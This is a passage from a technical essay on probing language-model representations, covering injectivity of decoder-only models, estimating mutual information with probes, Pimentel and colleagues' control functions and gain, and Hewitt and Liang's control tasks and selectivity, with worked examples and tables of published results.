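In a left-to-right model, the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the vector for "love" in "love is blind" is identical to the one in "love is kind" and in every other text that begins with "love". For decoder-only models, the 2020 premise is therefore false at every position except the last.

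"Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love thy neighbour". If these were the only two sentences and equally likely, the sentence would carry 1 bit of information about the part of speech of "love", and the vector would carry none. A probe given only the vector could do no better than guess, however powerful it was and however much data it had.

The equality can be repaired by replacing the sentence with the part the model has read. Let P be the text up to and including the word in question. If different values of P lead to different vectors, the earlier proof gives

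I(T; R) = I(T; P),

and the information missing from the vector is

I(T; S) − I(T; R) = I(T; S | P),

which is what the rest of the sentence adds about the label. For a word whose part of speech is clear from what precedes it, this is zero. It is likely to be larger for the first words of a sentence, and for grammatical relations to words that come later.

This matters when researchers compare models. If two representations both preserve the whole sentence, a difference in the probes' cross-entropy reflects only the probes' errors. If the comparison is between BERT, which processes text in both directions, and Llama, part of the difference may come from words that Llama had not yet processed. A probe on Llama can avoid this problem by using the last token's vector, but it then also needs an input specifying the word in question, because the last vector identifies only the sentence. The original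 theorem also still holds for all the vectors of a sentence taken together, since they include the last one.

Each of BERT's vectors can depend on the whole sentence, so the objection about later words does not arise, but the 2025 theorem covers only left-to-right models. Parts of the proof also apply to BERT, since attention in both directions is real-analytic and the example in which one attention head carries a difference to the last position still works. A theorem for BERT would still have to compare vectors at any two positions and deal with BERT's own training procedure. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that in a randomly initialised transformer, two texts with different tokens at some position have different vectors there. Their result doesn't cover training, or the same word, such as "love", in two different sentences.

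### Counting the available vectors

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision, so only finitely many vectors are possible. One can check whether there are enough for different sentences to have different vectors.

A vector in GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it holds at most 12,288 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, so specifying a text of 1,024 tokens can take about 15,990 bits. There are therefore more possible texts than vectors, and some texts must share a vector whatever the model's weights are. This argument applies only once texts reach 787 tokens. At 32 bits per coordinate, the vector has room for 24,576 bits, so texts of up to 1,024 tokens no longer have to share vectors.

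Larger models have longer vectors but accept much longer texts. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At 16 bits per coordinate, the possible texts outnumber the possible vectors beyond about 3,860 tokens, and at 32 bits beyond about 7,720. The model accepts texts of more than 100,000 tokens. For models with long contexts, higher precision therefore only raises the length at which collisions become unavoidable.

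These counts include every string of tokens, nearly all of which are nonsense. Ordinary text takes fewer bits because each word is partly predictable from the previous ones. If it needed 5 bits per token, 1,024 tokens would take about 5,120 bits, well under GPT-2's 12,288. The unavoidable collisions could then all involve strings that nobody would write. Probing studies mostly use single sentences, which are far below these limits, so the counting argument doesn't imply that any of them collide.

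### When the differences are real but tiny

Two distinct vectors can be too close together to tell apart in practice. Von Strauss proved that distinct vectors stay distinct if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. Moving the closest two by half that distance can make them coincide at their midpoint. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.001 apart, so shifting each vector by about 0.0005 could be enough to merge them.

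Rounding is one such disturbance. Von Strauss rounded each coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vectors to fewer bits. At 8 bits no two texts collided, but at 4 bits there were 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. His method spaces the permitted values evenly across the range set by the largest coordinate in the layer. If that coordinate were 100, the permitted values would be about 0.8 apart at 8 bits and about 13 apart at 4 bits, where every coordinate between −6 and 6 would become zero. He acknowledges that more careful rounding would do less damage, so the 1,713 collisions reflect his method as well as the model.

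Rounding the weights instead changes the function that the model computes, but the resulting vectors can still have many digits. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* found no collisions in three models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. The smallest distances between final-layer vectors grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1 at 4 bits and 2.4 to 5.2 at 8 bits. SipIt also recovered 50 short texts exactly from each of two models with 4-bit weights. A model with heavily compressed weights may therefore keep texts apart even though heavily compressed copies of its vectors do not.

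The difficulty for probing is that, without noise, mutual information depends on whether vectors differ and not on how much. For example, a coordinate that is 0 for nouns and 0.001 for verbs, which are equally common, holds 1 bit of information about the label, just as it would if the values were 0 and 1,000. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduces the mutual information to about 0.002 bits, and the best possible classifier then gets 52% of the labels right. If the two values had been 0 and 0.1, the same noise would have left almost the whole bit intact. With any noise, the information depends on the distances between vectors, so two injective representations of the same sentences may contain different amounts.

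The vectors for two different texts are more likely to be close together when the texts are long. Von Strauss measured how far the final-layer vector moves for each token that differs between two texts. In the most difficult 1% of pairs, this distance tended to shrink as the texts got longer, especially in the larger models.

He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked the distances between texts during training. Relative to the length of the vectors, the distance between close neighbours stayed near its initial value of about 0.2, so training did not spread texts further apart in general. But how well someone can read parts of speech through noise depends on the distance between words with different labels, and training could increase that distance without changing the overall spacing.

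## Estimating the information with the strongest available probe

Even if a model keeps all the information in its sentences, the equality theorem doesn't give the number of bits that concern a particular label. To estimate that number, researchers have to choose and train a probe. The usual advice in 2020 was to prefer simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues instead advise using the probe that performs best, however complex it is, because they define probing as estimating mutual information.

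### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

A probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), exceeds H(T | R) by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's estimates. This excess is never negative, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits about the label. A better probe would have a lower cross-entropy and raise this estimate, but never above the true value, apart from sampling error.

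A weak probe can miss the information completely. Take the earlier example of two coordinates that are each 0 or 1, with the label "singular" if they are equal and "plural" if they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the label has 1 bit of entropy, and the coordinates hold all of it. A linear probe can do no better than ignore the coordinates and give each label a probability of 1/2, so its lowest cross-entropy is also 1 bit and the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A probe with a few nonlinear units recovers the whole bit.

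The bound requires measuring cross-entropy on text the probe was not trained on. A large probe can memorise the labels of its training words even if those labels are random, and its low cross-entropy on those words would wrongly suggest that the representations contain a lot of information about the labels. Pimentel and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best probe and a separate test set to measure its cross-entropy.

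They also rejected Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. They called it a false dichotomy, since the information in the representation limits how well a probe can predict the label from it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the question in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They pointed out that a low cross-entropy can come from a high I(T; R) or from a small KL divergence, and matched these to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations.

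Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that cross-entropy alone is not enough to select a good probe. This is unconvincing if all the candidate probes use the same representation, because I(T; R) is then the same for all of them and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy also has the smallest divergence. But their point matters when researchers compare two representations, because the lower cross-entropy may reflect either more information or an easier rule.

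### Control functions and gain

A probe could get many of those 3.38 bits from the word alone. To subtract that part, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions. A control function c removes information from the representation, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the labels. The control functions in the 2020 experiments first recover the word from its contextual vector, which is possible in principle if every vector is unique. They then look up a fixed vector for that word, so the result no longer depends on the context.

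The gain is the information lost in this process:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

By the data-processing inequality, it cannot be negative. It also equals a conditional mutual information, meaning the information that R gives about T to someone who already knows c(R). The chain rule of information theory splits what R and c(R) jointly reveal about the label into two parts:

I(T; R, c(R)) = I(T; c(R)) + I(T; R | c(R)).

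Since c(R) is computed from R, anyone who has R learns nothing more from c(R), and the left-hand side is just I(T; R). Moving I(T; c(R)) to the other side gives

G = I(T; R | c(R)).

Suppose R determines whether a word is a noun, a verb or an adjective, and c keeps only whether it is a noun. The part of speech has an entropy of 1.5 bits, as before. Then c(R) holds 1 of the 1.5 bits, so the gain is 0.5 bits.

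In practice, researchers train one probe on R and another on c(R), and subtract their cross-entropies:

estimated gain = H_q(T | c(R)) − H_q(T | R).

Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the corresponding conditional entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound on anything. Writing KL_R and KL_c for the average errors of the two probes,

estimated gain = G − KL_R + KL_c.

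Errors in the probe on R lower the estimated gain, and errors in the probe on c(R) raise it. If the true gain is 0.5 bits, KL_R is 0.7 and KL_c is 0.1, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.1 bits. The true gain lies between the estimate minus KL_c and the estimate plus KL_R, but nobody can calculate either error without knowing the true probabilities, so one can only make both probes as good as possible.

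### The experiment in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages whose annotated corpora varied widely in size. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors.

They compared BERT with two kinds of fixed word vectors, fastText and one-hot. The fastText vectors were trained separately for each language. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the coordinate for its word and 0 everywhere else, so, like a random vector, it doesn't indicate which words are similar.

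For each estimate they trained 50 multilayer perceptrons, choosing the number of layers, their size and other settings at random, and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The estimated gains, in bits, were:

| Language | Training words | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency label, over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
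| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

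(The word counts are for part-of-speech labelling; those for dependency labels are slightly lower.)

On part-of-speech labelling, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that most of the information about a word's part of speech comes from the word itself, which makes the task a poor test of the syntactic information in a model's representations.

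On dependency labels, which rely more on context, BERT was ahead in every language. Its largest gain was 0.55 bits in English, or 12.2% of H(T). Pimentel and colleagues considered this modest and described it as at most 12% more information than the baseline. Dividing by H(T) understates the gain, because fastText had already removed most of the uncertainty about the English labels. It left 1.00 bits and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText.

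### What the negative gains show

One can recover a word from its BERT vector, so that vector holds at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. The true gain therefore cannot be negative, and the negative estimates must come from the probes or from sampling error. In Turkish, the probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits and the probe on fastText 0.23, so KL_R must exceed KL_c by at least 0.13 bits, ignoring sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to finite training data, from which a probe cannot learn well enough to recover the word and what follows from it.

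By the paper's own standard, the probe on BERT was not the best available in Turkish. A probe may process its input in any way, so it could recover the word from BERT's vector, look up the word's fastText vector and apply the fastText probe. That would reduce its cross-entropy to 0.23 bits and raise the lower bound on BERT's information from 2.67 to 2.80 bits. In every language with a negative gain, the fastText probe gives a better bound on the information in BERT's vectors. Following the advice to use the best probe would mean using this method, but nobody would take the result as a discovery about BERT.

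The one-hot results show the same problem in the positive estimates. A one-hot vector identifies the word exactly, so a fastText vector can't carry more information about its part of speech. In theory, BERT's gain over fastText must therefore be at least as large as its gain over one-hot vectors, and the two are equal if every word has its own fastText vector. But in every language, the estimated gain over fastText is smaller. In Tamil, it is −0.11 bits, compared with 0.99 bits over one-hot vectors, although the two should be nearly equal. Most of this 1.10-bit difference must arise because parts of speech are easier to learn from fastText vectors than from one-hot vectors when the probe is trained on 6,329 labelled words.

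The gain also has a ceiling, because context can't remove more uncertainty than the word leaves about its tag. Pimentel and colleagues counted how often each word had each tag in the corpora and estimated this ceiling at 0.26 bits in English, 0.14 in Korean and 0.08 in Turkish. Estimates made this way tend to be too low, because a word that appears once has only one tag in the corpus and so contributes no uncertainty even if it is ambiguous. Still, the estimated gain over fastText in Korean, 0.27 bits, is almost twice the estimated ceiling. Either the estimated ceiling is much too low, or errors by the fastText probe made BERT's gain look larger than it was.

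Training corpus size doesn't explain which gains are negative. Marathi has the smallest corpus and a gain of 0.14 bits, while Finnish has over fifty times as much text and a gain of −0.06 bits. But the Marathi test set has only 412 words, and the results have no confidence intervals. If the difference in surprisal between the two probes had a standard deviation of 2 bits across words, the standard error for Marathi would be about 0.1 bits.

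Pimentel and Cotterell later proposed a measure that allows negative values. Bayesian mutual information, as they call it, measures what a probe has extracted after N examples. It does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can add information and a representation can mislead its reader. In their example, two variables are unrelated, but a reader initially expects them to match. If each variable has two equally likely values and the reader starts with a belief of 2/3 that they match, learning one variable raises the reader's cross-entropy on the other from 1 bit to about 1.08 bits. The information the reader gains is therefore negative, although the mutual information between the variables is zero.

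On this view, the Turkish result of −0.13 bits fairly measures how much easier fastText made parts of speech to predict with this corpus and this kind of probe, but it doesn't measure the gain. Pimentel and Cotterell's own learning curves agree reasonably well, showing multilingual BERT to be roughly as informative as fastText for part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Marathi and Turkish.

### Whether to choose the best probe

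Researchers who want to establish how much information a representation holds at minimum can use the strongest available probe without having to justify a restriction to linear rules or one hidden layer. Other laboratories can later raise this lower bound with better probes without contradicting the earlier result. Measuring information in bits also makes tasks with different numbers of labels easier to compare than measuring accuracy does. On average over the eleven languages, the probes on BERT removed 88% of the uncertainty about parts of speech and 80% of the uncertainty about dependency labels.

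The advice to use the strongest available probe works badly for comparing models. If BERT and an untrained copy of it both keep all the information in the sentence, any difference between their results is probe error, which better probes would remove. Pimentel and Cotterell acknowledged this a year later when they wrote that, with unlimited data and computation, there would be no point in using pretrained models.

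Using the best available probe doesn't really avoid arbitrary limits either. In the 2020 experiments, "best available" meant the best of 50 multilayer perceptrons trained on one corpus. A larger search or a bigger corpus would have changed the figures, and could have changed the sign of some gains. Researchers who use only linear probes at least state their limit in advance. Conditional probing, a later method, still measures what a representation adds to a baseline, but specifies what kind of probe may be used.

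### How recent estimates deal with bias

Researchers still estimate mutual information from the internal states of language models, some with trained classifiers. *TELL-TALE* (2025) uses this approach to explain why removing certain layers can make a model more accurate. It estimates how much each layer's vectors reveal about the answer to a question, and finds pronounced drops at several layers of large models, which it interprets as bottlenecks. But if different texts keep different vectors at every layer, as the evidence on injectivity suggests, the true information cannot drop. The drops are more likely in the amount that the classifier can extract. They could still matter to the model, since its later layers are also limited in what they can extract.

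Training a separate probe for each model adds another source of variation, because one probe may train better than another. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares models that carry out intermediate reasoning steps in vectors instead of words. It avoids this variation by training a single probe on the pooled vectors from all the models, although that probe may suit some models' vectors better than others.

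Other studies estimate the information by counting, without training a classifier. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025), inspired by the 2020 paper, takes one coordinate at a time, sorts its values into ten bins, and compares the bins with a yes-or-no linguistic property. Ten bins need few examples to fill, but this method misses information that several coordinates hold jointly. In the singular and plural example above, each coordinate alone holds zero bits about the label.

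Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, apply a softer form of binning to whole vectors. They scale each vector to length one, compare its direction with a set of random directions, and assign it partly to each, with more weight on the closest. They average these weights over all the texts, and separately over the texts with each label, then calculate the entropy of each resulting distribution. The difference between the overall entropy and the entropy within labels is their estimate of the mutual information. Across 47 models, the estimated information about which of two responses people prefer correlated at 0.76 with performance on six benchmarks.

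Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that most methods underestimate the entropy of a vector space, and they claim only that their estimates are useful for comparisons. Using the same 10,000 samples for every model removes differences due to the choice of text, but the size of the underestimate could still vary with how each model arranges its vectors.

Their estimates also show models losing information about the input later in pretraining, which seems to contradict the injectivity theorem. This apparent loss probably arises because soft binning blurs nearby directions together, much as noise would. The estimate can therefore change when the arrangement of the vectors changes, even if the exact mutual information stays the same.

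*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise compresses hidden states before measuring how much they reveal about later ones. It also tried two-layer probes, but the results were inconclusive. It warns that powerful probes can learn mappings that the language model does not implement, which is close to Hewitt and Liang's original concern.

Research on speech uses the same difference of cross-entropies as the 2020 paper. *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology* (2025) estimates the information between a text and its prosody (features such as pitch and stress). *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) trains models to predict a sentence's syntax from its text, its prosody or both, and treats their cross-entropies as upper bounds on the entropies. When there are only a few possible labels, as in part-of-speech probing, H(T) can be estimated quite accurately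 by counting. Counting isn't feasible for whole syntactic trees, so a model has to estimate H(T) too, and the result is again a difference between two upper bounds.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, recommend such differences even though they are not guaranteed to be either lower or upper bounds. They proved that if a method gives a valid lower bound 99% of the time for any distribution, then on N ≥ 50 samples it will almost always report at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the 24,958 words in the English part-of-speech test set, this is about 36 bits. The limit doesn't matter for a label with an entropy of 3.61 bits, but it rules out guaranteed lower bounds of hundreds of bits.

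The most direct way to check an estimator for bias is to test it on data where the answer is known. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, did this after one of their own findings failed to replicate. They had studied a protein language model using critics, which are networks that learn to distinguish true pairs of values from shuffled ones. Their first run suggested that the model's later layers lose more information about interactions among three or four mutations than about simpler effects, with a difference of −0.107. A second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and the sign depended on how they paired the test data. In one case, identical code gave scores of −0.064 and 0.623 on two machines.

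They then generated artificial data with a known amount of mutual information and as many dimensions as the vectors of two other protein models. Three kinds of estimator gave stable results and ranked strong and weak signals correctly, but all of them recovered much less information than the data contained. A critic given only the data's value along the direction carrying the signal, one number instead of thousands, recovered 98.7% of the information in 4,096 dimensions and 93.3% in 5,120. The test doesn't show whether the other critics failed because they had to find that direction or because their input was so large. It does show that getting the same estimate repeatedly is not enough to establish that the estimate is correct.

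## Probe capacity and control tasks

Researchers have usually preferred simple probes, partly because probes given enough labelled text did almost as well on untrained encoders as on trained ones.

### Probes on untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network common before transformers, trained on four tasks, including language modelling and translation. They also included an untrained LSTM with random weights. They then trained a multilayer perceptron with 1,000 hidden units on the vectors from each network to predict either a word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 categories that describe how the word combines with its neighbours.

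With all the labelled text, the untrained LSTM was 3 percentage points behind the best trained model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the text, a few hundred sentences, it fell below every trained model and even below a lookup that gives each word its most common tag in the training text. The best trained model's score dropped only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags with the smaller training set.

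Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. An untrained LSTM still mixes each word with its neighbours in a fixed way, so each word's vector contains information about the words nearby, and a probe with enough training examples can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector. The probes did better with vectors from the untrained LSTM than with those from any trained one. The trained models' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from easier access to the neighbouring words.

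The equality theorem leads one to expect the gap to shrink as the probe gets more data, provided that both networks keep the sentence.

### What gives a probe capacity

A probe family has high capacity if it can fit many different rules, including arbitrary ones. Adding hidden layers or more units per layer raises capacity. A linear probe that sorts ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors into 45 parts of speech has 46,125 parameters, while a perceptron with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about 1.07 million.

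Researchers can also lower the capacity of a linear probe by limiting the rank of its matrix. A rank-10 probe compresses the vector to ten numbers, then computes all 45 scores from those. Regularisation instead discourages some rules during training without removing them from the family. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout randomly sets some of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero, and early stopping ends training after a fixed number of steps.

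More training data lets a probe memorise more, much as a larger probe family would. A probe can only store the labels of words it has seen, and a larger corpus contains more of them.

A high-capacity probe's accuracy is ambiguous because the probe may have memorised a label for each word, as in the earlier example of "walk". A probe that cannot store thousands of word labels could not reach high accuracy this way. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a probe can memorise from the vectors being probed.

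### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang measure this by replacing the real labels with random ones. They start from a list of all the distinct words in the corpus and draw one label for each, using the frequencies of the real labels. Every occurrence of a word then gets that word's label, whatever the context. For a corpus consisting of "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", with three possible labels, the draw might come out like this:

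| Word | Real label in "love is blind" | Real label in "greed can blind love" | Control label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | noun | noun | verb |
| is | verb | | adjective |
| blind | adjective | verb | noun |
| greed | | noun | noun |
| can | | verb | adjective |

They then train a new probe from the same family on the same vectors to predict the control labels, and test it on new sentences. For "greed is blind", the right answers are now noun, adjective, noun. The probe can predict them only if it can identify each word from its vector and has stored that word's label. The label of "greed" doesn't help predict the label of "blind", and grammatical information in the vectors doesn't help predict either.

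The probe can only guess for words that did not occur in training. If 95% of the words in the test text occurred in training and the best guess is right for 20% of the others, the highest expected accuracy is 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 96%.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with high selectivity does well on the real task although it is poor at memorising arbitrary labels for words.

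Dependency edge prediction needs a different control, because the answer is the position of a word's head and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word one of three rules for choosing its head: the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. If "blind" is assigned the rule "first", its head is "love" in "love is blind" and "greed" in "greed can blind love".

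### Linear and multilayer probes on ELMo

The main experiments used the first layer of ELMo. For edges, the counterpart of the linear probe is a bilinear one, which scores a possible head by multiplying its vector and the word's vector with a matrix between them. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the real task, the accuracy on the control task and the selectivity, in percentage points:

| Task and probe | No regularisation | Dropout of 0.4 | Settings chosen for selectivity |
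|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
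| Edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe and the perceptrons score within 0.1 points of each other without regularisation, but the perceptrons memorise random labels far better. That ability could easily explain their tiny advantage on the real task.

For the part-of-speech probes in the last column, Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layers from 1,000 units to ten and the linear probe's rank to ten. Accuracy on the real task fell by at most 0.2 points, while the one-layer perceptron's control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. The usual probes were therefore much larger than the task required. The rank-10 linear probe and the ten-unit one-layer perceptron have almost the same number of parameters (10,735 and 10,745), but the perceptron's control accuracy is over 16 points higher, so parameter count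 is a poor measure of how much a probe can memorise.

Dropout was then the most common way to regularize probes, but it did not make the part-of-speech perceptrons more selective. With dropout, the bilinear probe's control accuracy fell by almost 9 points while its real accuracy rose. That probe was more selective with dropout than with the weight decay chosen for it in the last column. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity on parts of speech, but on edges it also lowered real accuracy a lot.

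Selectivities for different tasks are hard to compare. In the edge control, a probe has to store only which of three rules each word follows, whereas the part-of-speech control has 45 labels. This may partly explain why even the bilinear probe gets 82.4% on the edge control. The low selectivities for edges therefore don't show that ELMo encodes syntax less well than parts of speech.

The edge results also show a drawback of preferring selective probes. Perceptrons were the most accurate probes for edges even with settings chosen for selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees. They accept that a perceptron may sometimes be the better choice.

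### Which layer of ELMo represents parts of speech better

Several earlier studies had found that probes label parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with selectivity, and added an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The results for parts of speech were:

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
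|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate but clearly less selective than probes on the second. A perceptron probe on the second layer is no more accurate than one on the untrained LSTM, so accuracy alone might suggest that the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech.

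Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer get part of their accuracy from word identity. The linear probe's control accuracy (its real-task accuracy minus its selectivity) supports the first claim, falling from 75.7% on the untrained LSTM to 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. But it doesn't show how much the probe relied on word identity for the real task, because a probe that can memorise words may not need to. The pattern is also less general than they claim, since the bilinear probe for edges was slightly less selective on the second layer (6.2) than on the first (6.7).

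Pimentel and colleagues concluded instead that a perceptron is too weak if it finds no advantage in ELMo's second layer over the untrained LSTM, and that a stronger probe would reduce the risk of misjudging the layer. They took the linear results to mean only that ELMo may make the information more accessible. But accessibility is what matters to someone who wants to know what training achieved, and a stronger probe would tend to hide differences in it.

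The perceptrons often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, while the linear probes rarely did. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the perceptrons were combining separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that ELMo did not encode. Pimentel and colleagues replied that more complex probes are more accurate overall, so selective probes must mislead more often. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether ELMo or the probe combined the signs, which was Hewitt and Liang's concern.

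### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that control labels remove the ambiguity of language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the task doesn't resemble a natural one. However, the probe has nothing to memorise unless each word has a fixed label. If each occurrence had its own random label, every probe family's control accuracy on new text would be at chance.

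The objection does identify a real gap in control tasks, which measure how well a probe memorises single words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes memorise combinations of words. For example, a probe might memorise that "love" is a noun before "is" and a verb before "thy". High selectivity on Hewitt and Liang's task doesn't rule this out, but a control task that assigns random labels to pairs of neighbouring words would test for it.

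Another objection is that a lookup table solves the control task perfectly, apart from unknown words. The table returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new, and Pimentel and colleagues note that it has no learned parameters. But it stores an entry for every word in the training text, so it has a lot of capacity even without gradient descent. It also receives the words themselves, whereas a probe has to recognise them from their vectors. The control task measures how closely a probe family can imitate such a table from the vectors, so we should expect the table itself to succeed.

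Pimentel and colleagues raise the most serious objection when they ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, given that speakers of a language have to memorise a lot, including the meaning of every word. Whether this matters depends on whether the language model or the probe did the memorising. If the language model has stored the fact that French "table" is feminine, that is part of what it has learned about French, and a probe should be able to find it. But if the probe learned the gender of "table" from its own training labels, its success isn't evidence about the model. Selectivity can't distinguish these cases, because it only measures whether the probe could have memorised the word. Testing the probe on nouns absent from its training text would help, since it would have no stored labels for them.

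### A probe that passes one check and fails the other

The untrained baseline and the control task can give opposite verdicts on the same probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, probed GPT-2 without attaching a classifier. They gave the frozen model a sentence followed by the word in question, and read its answer from the probabilities it gave to a set of special label tokens. Written instructions worked poorly, so they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to steer the model instead. They compared this method with a linear probe and a perceptron on the original GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

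| Probe | Part of speech, trained | Control task, trained | Part of speech, random | Control task, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Perceptron | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the random model, prompting is barely more accurate than always giving the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns very little by itself. With the trained model, prompting memorises the control task better than the other two methods, so it has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80 points.

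Li and colleagues conclude that control tasks rest on a false assumption. If random labels isolated the probe's contribution, control accuracy would not depend on the representation, but it fell sharply for all three probes with the random model. They are right that control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers had already shown.

The poor result with random weights doesn't rule out memorisation by the prompting method. The trained prefix affects the computation inside GPT-2, so the frozen model is in effect part of the probe. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that a prefix can steer a trained model but gets lost in the noise of a random one. If so, the poor result shows only that the method needs a trained model to work. The 74.48% is direct evidence that the method can memorise when it has one. It would therefore be risky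 to assume that the prompting results reflect nothing learned from the labels.

The untrained baseline also varies a lot. Li and colleagues' probes labelled fewer than half of the words correctly on a GPT-2 with random weights, while Hewitt and Liang's perceptron reached 97.1% on an untrained LSTM. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the LSTM received trained word vectors and Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass over the data. Beating an untrained model means little unless the study specifies which parts were untrained and how long the probe trained.

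### Whether selectivity and gain agree

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks are nearly equivalent to the control functions with which Pimentel and colleagues replaced them. To compare them, they measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, as the control task's cross-entropy minus the real task's. Let T′ be the control label. Both cross-entropies can be split up in the same way as before:

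H_q(T′ | R) = H(T′) − I(T′; R) + KL_T′

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL_R,

where KL_T′ and KL_R are the average errors of the two probes. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

selectivity in bits = I(T; R) − KL_R + KL_T′ + [H(T′) − H(T) − I(T′; R)].

The estimated gain is G − KL_R + KL_c, where KL_R is the error of the real probe and KL_c is the error of the probe on the control function's output. For a fixed representation, each measure equals a constant that does not depend on the probe, minus the error of the real probe, plus the error of a control probe. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two measures should select similar probes.

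Their derivation treats the control labels as independent of the representation, so that I(T′; R) is zero. This is not true of Hewitt and Liang's labels. Each word has a fixed label, and a representation that preserves the sentence also identifies the word, so R determines T′ completely and I(T′; R) equals H(T′). The expression then becomes

selectivity in bits = KL_T′ − KL_R − H(T | R).

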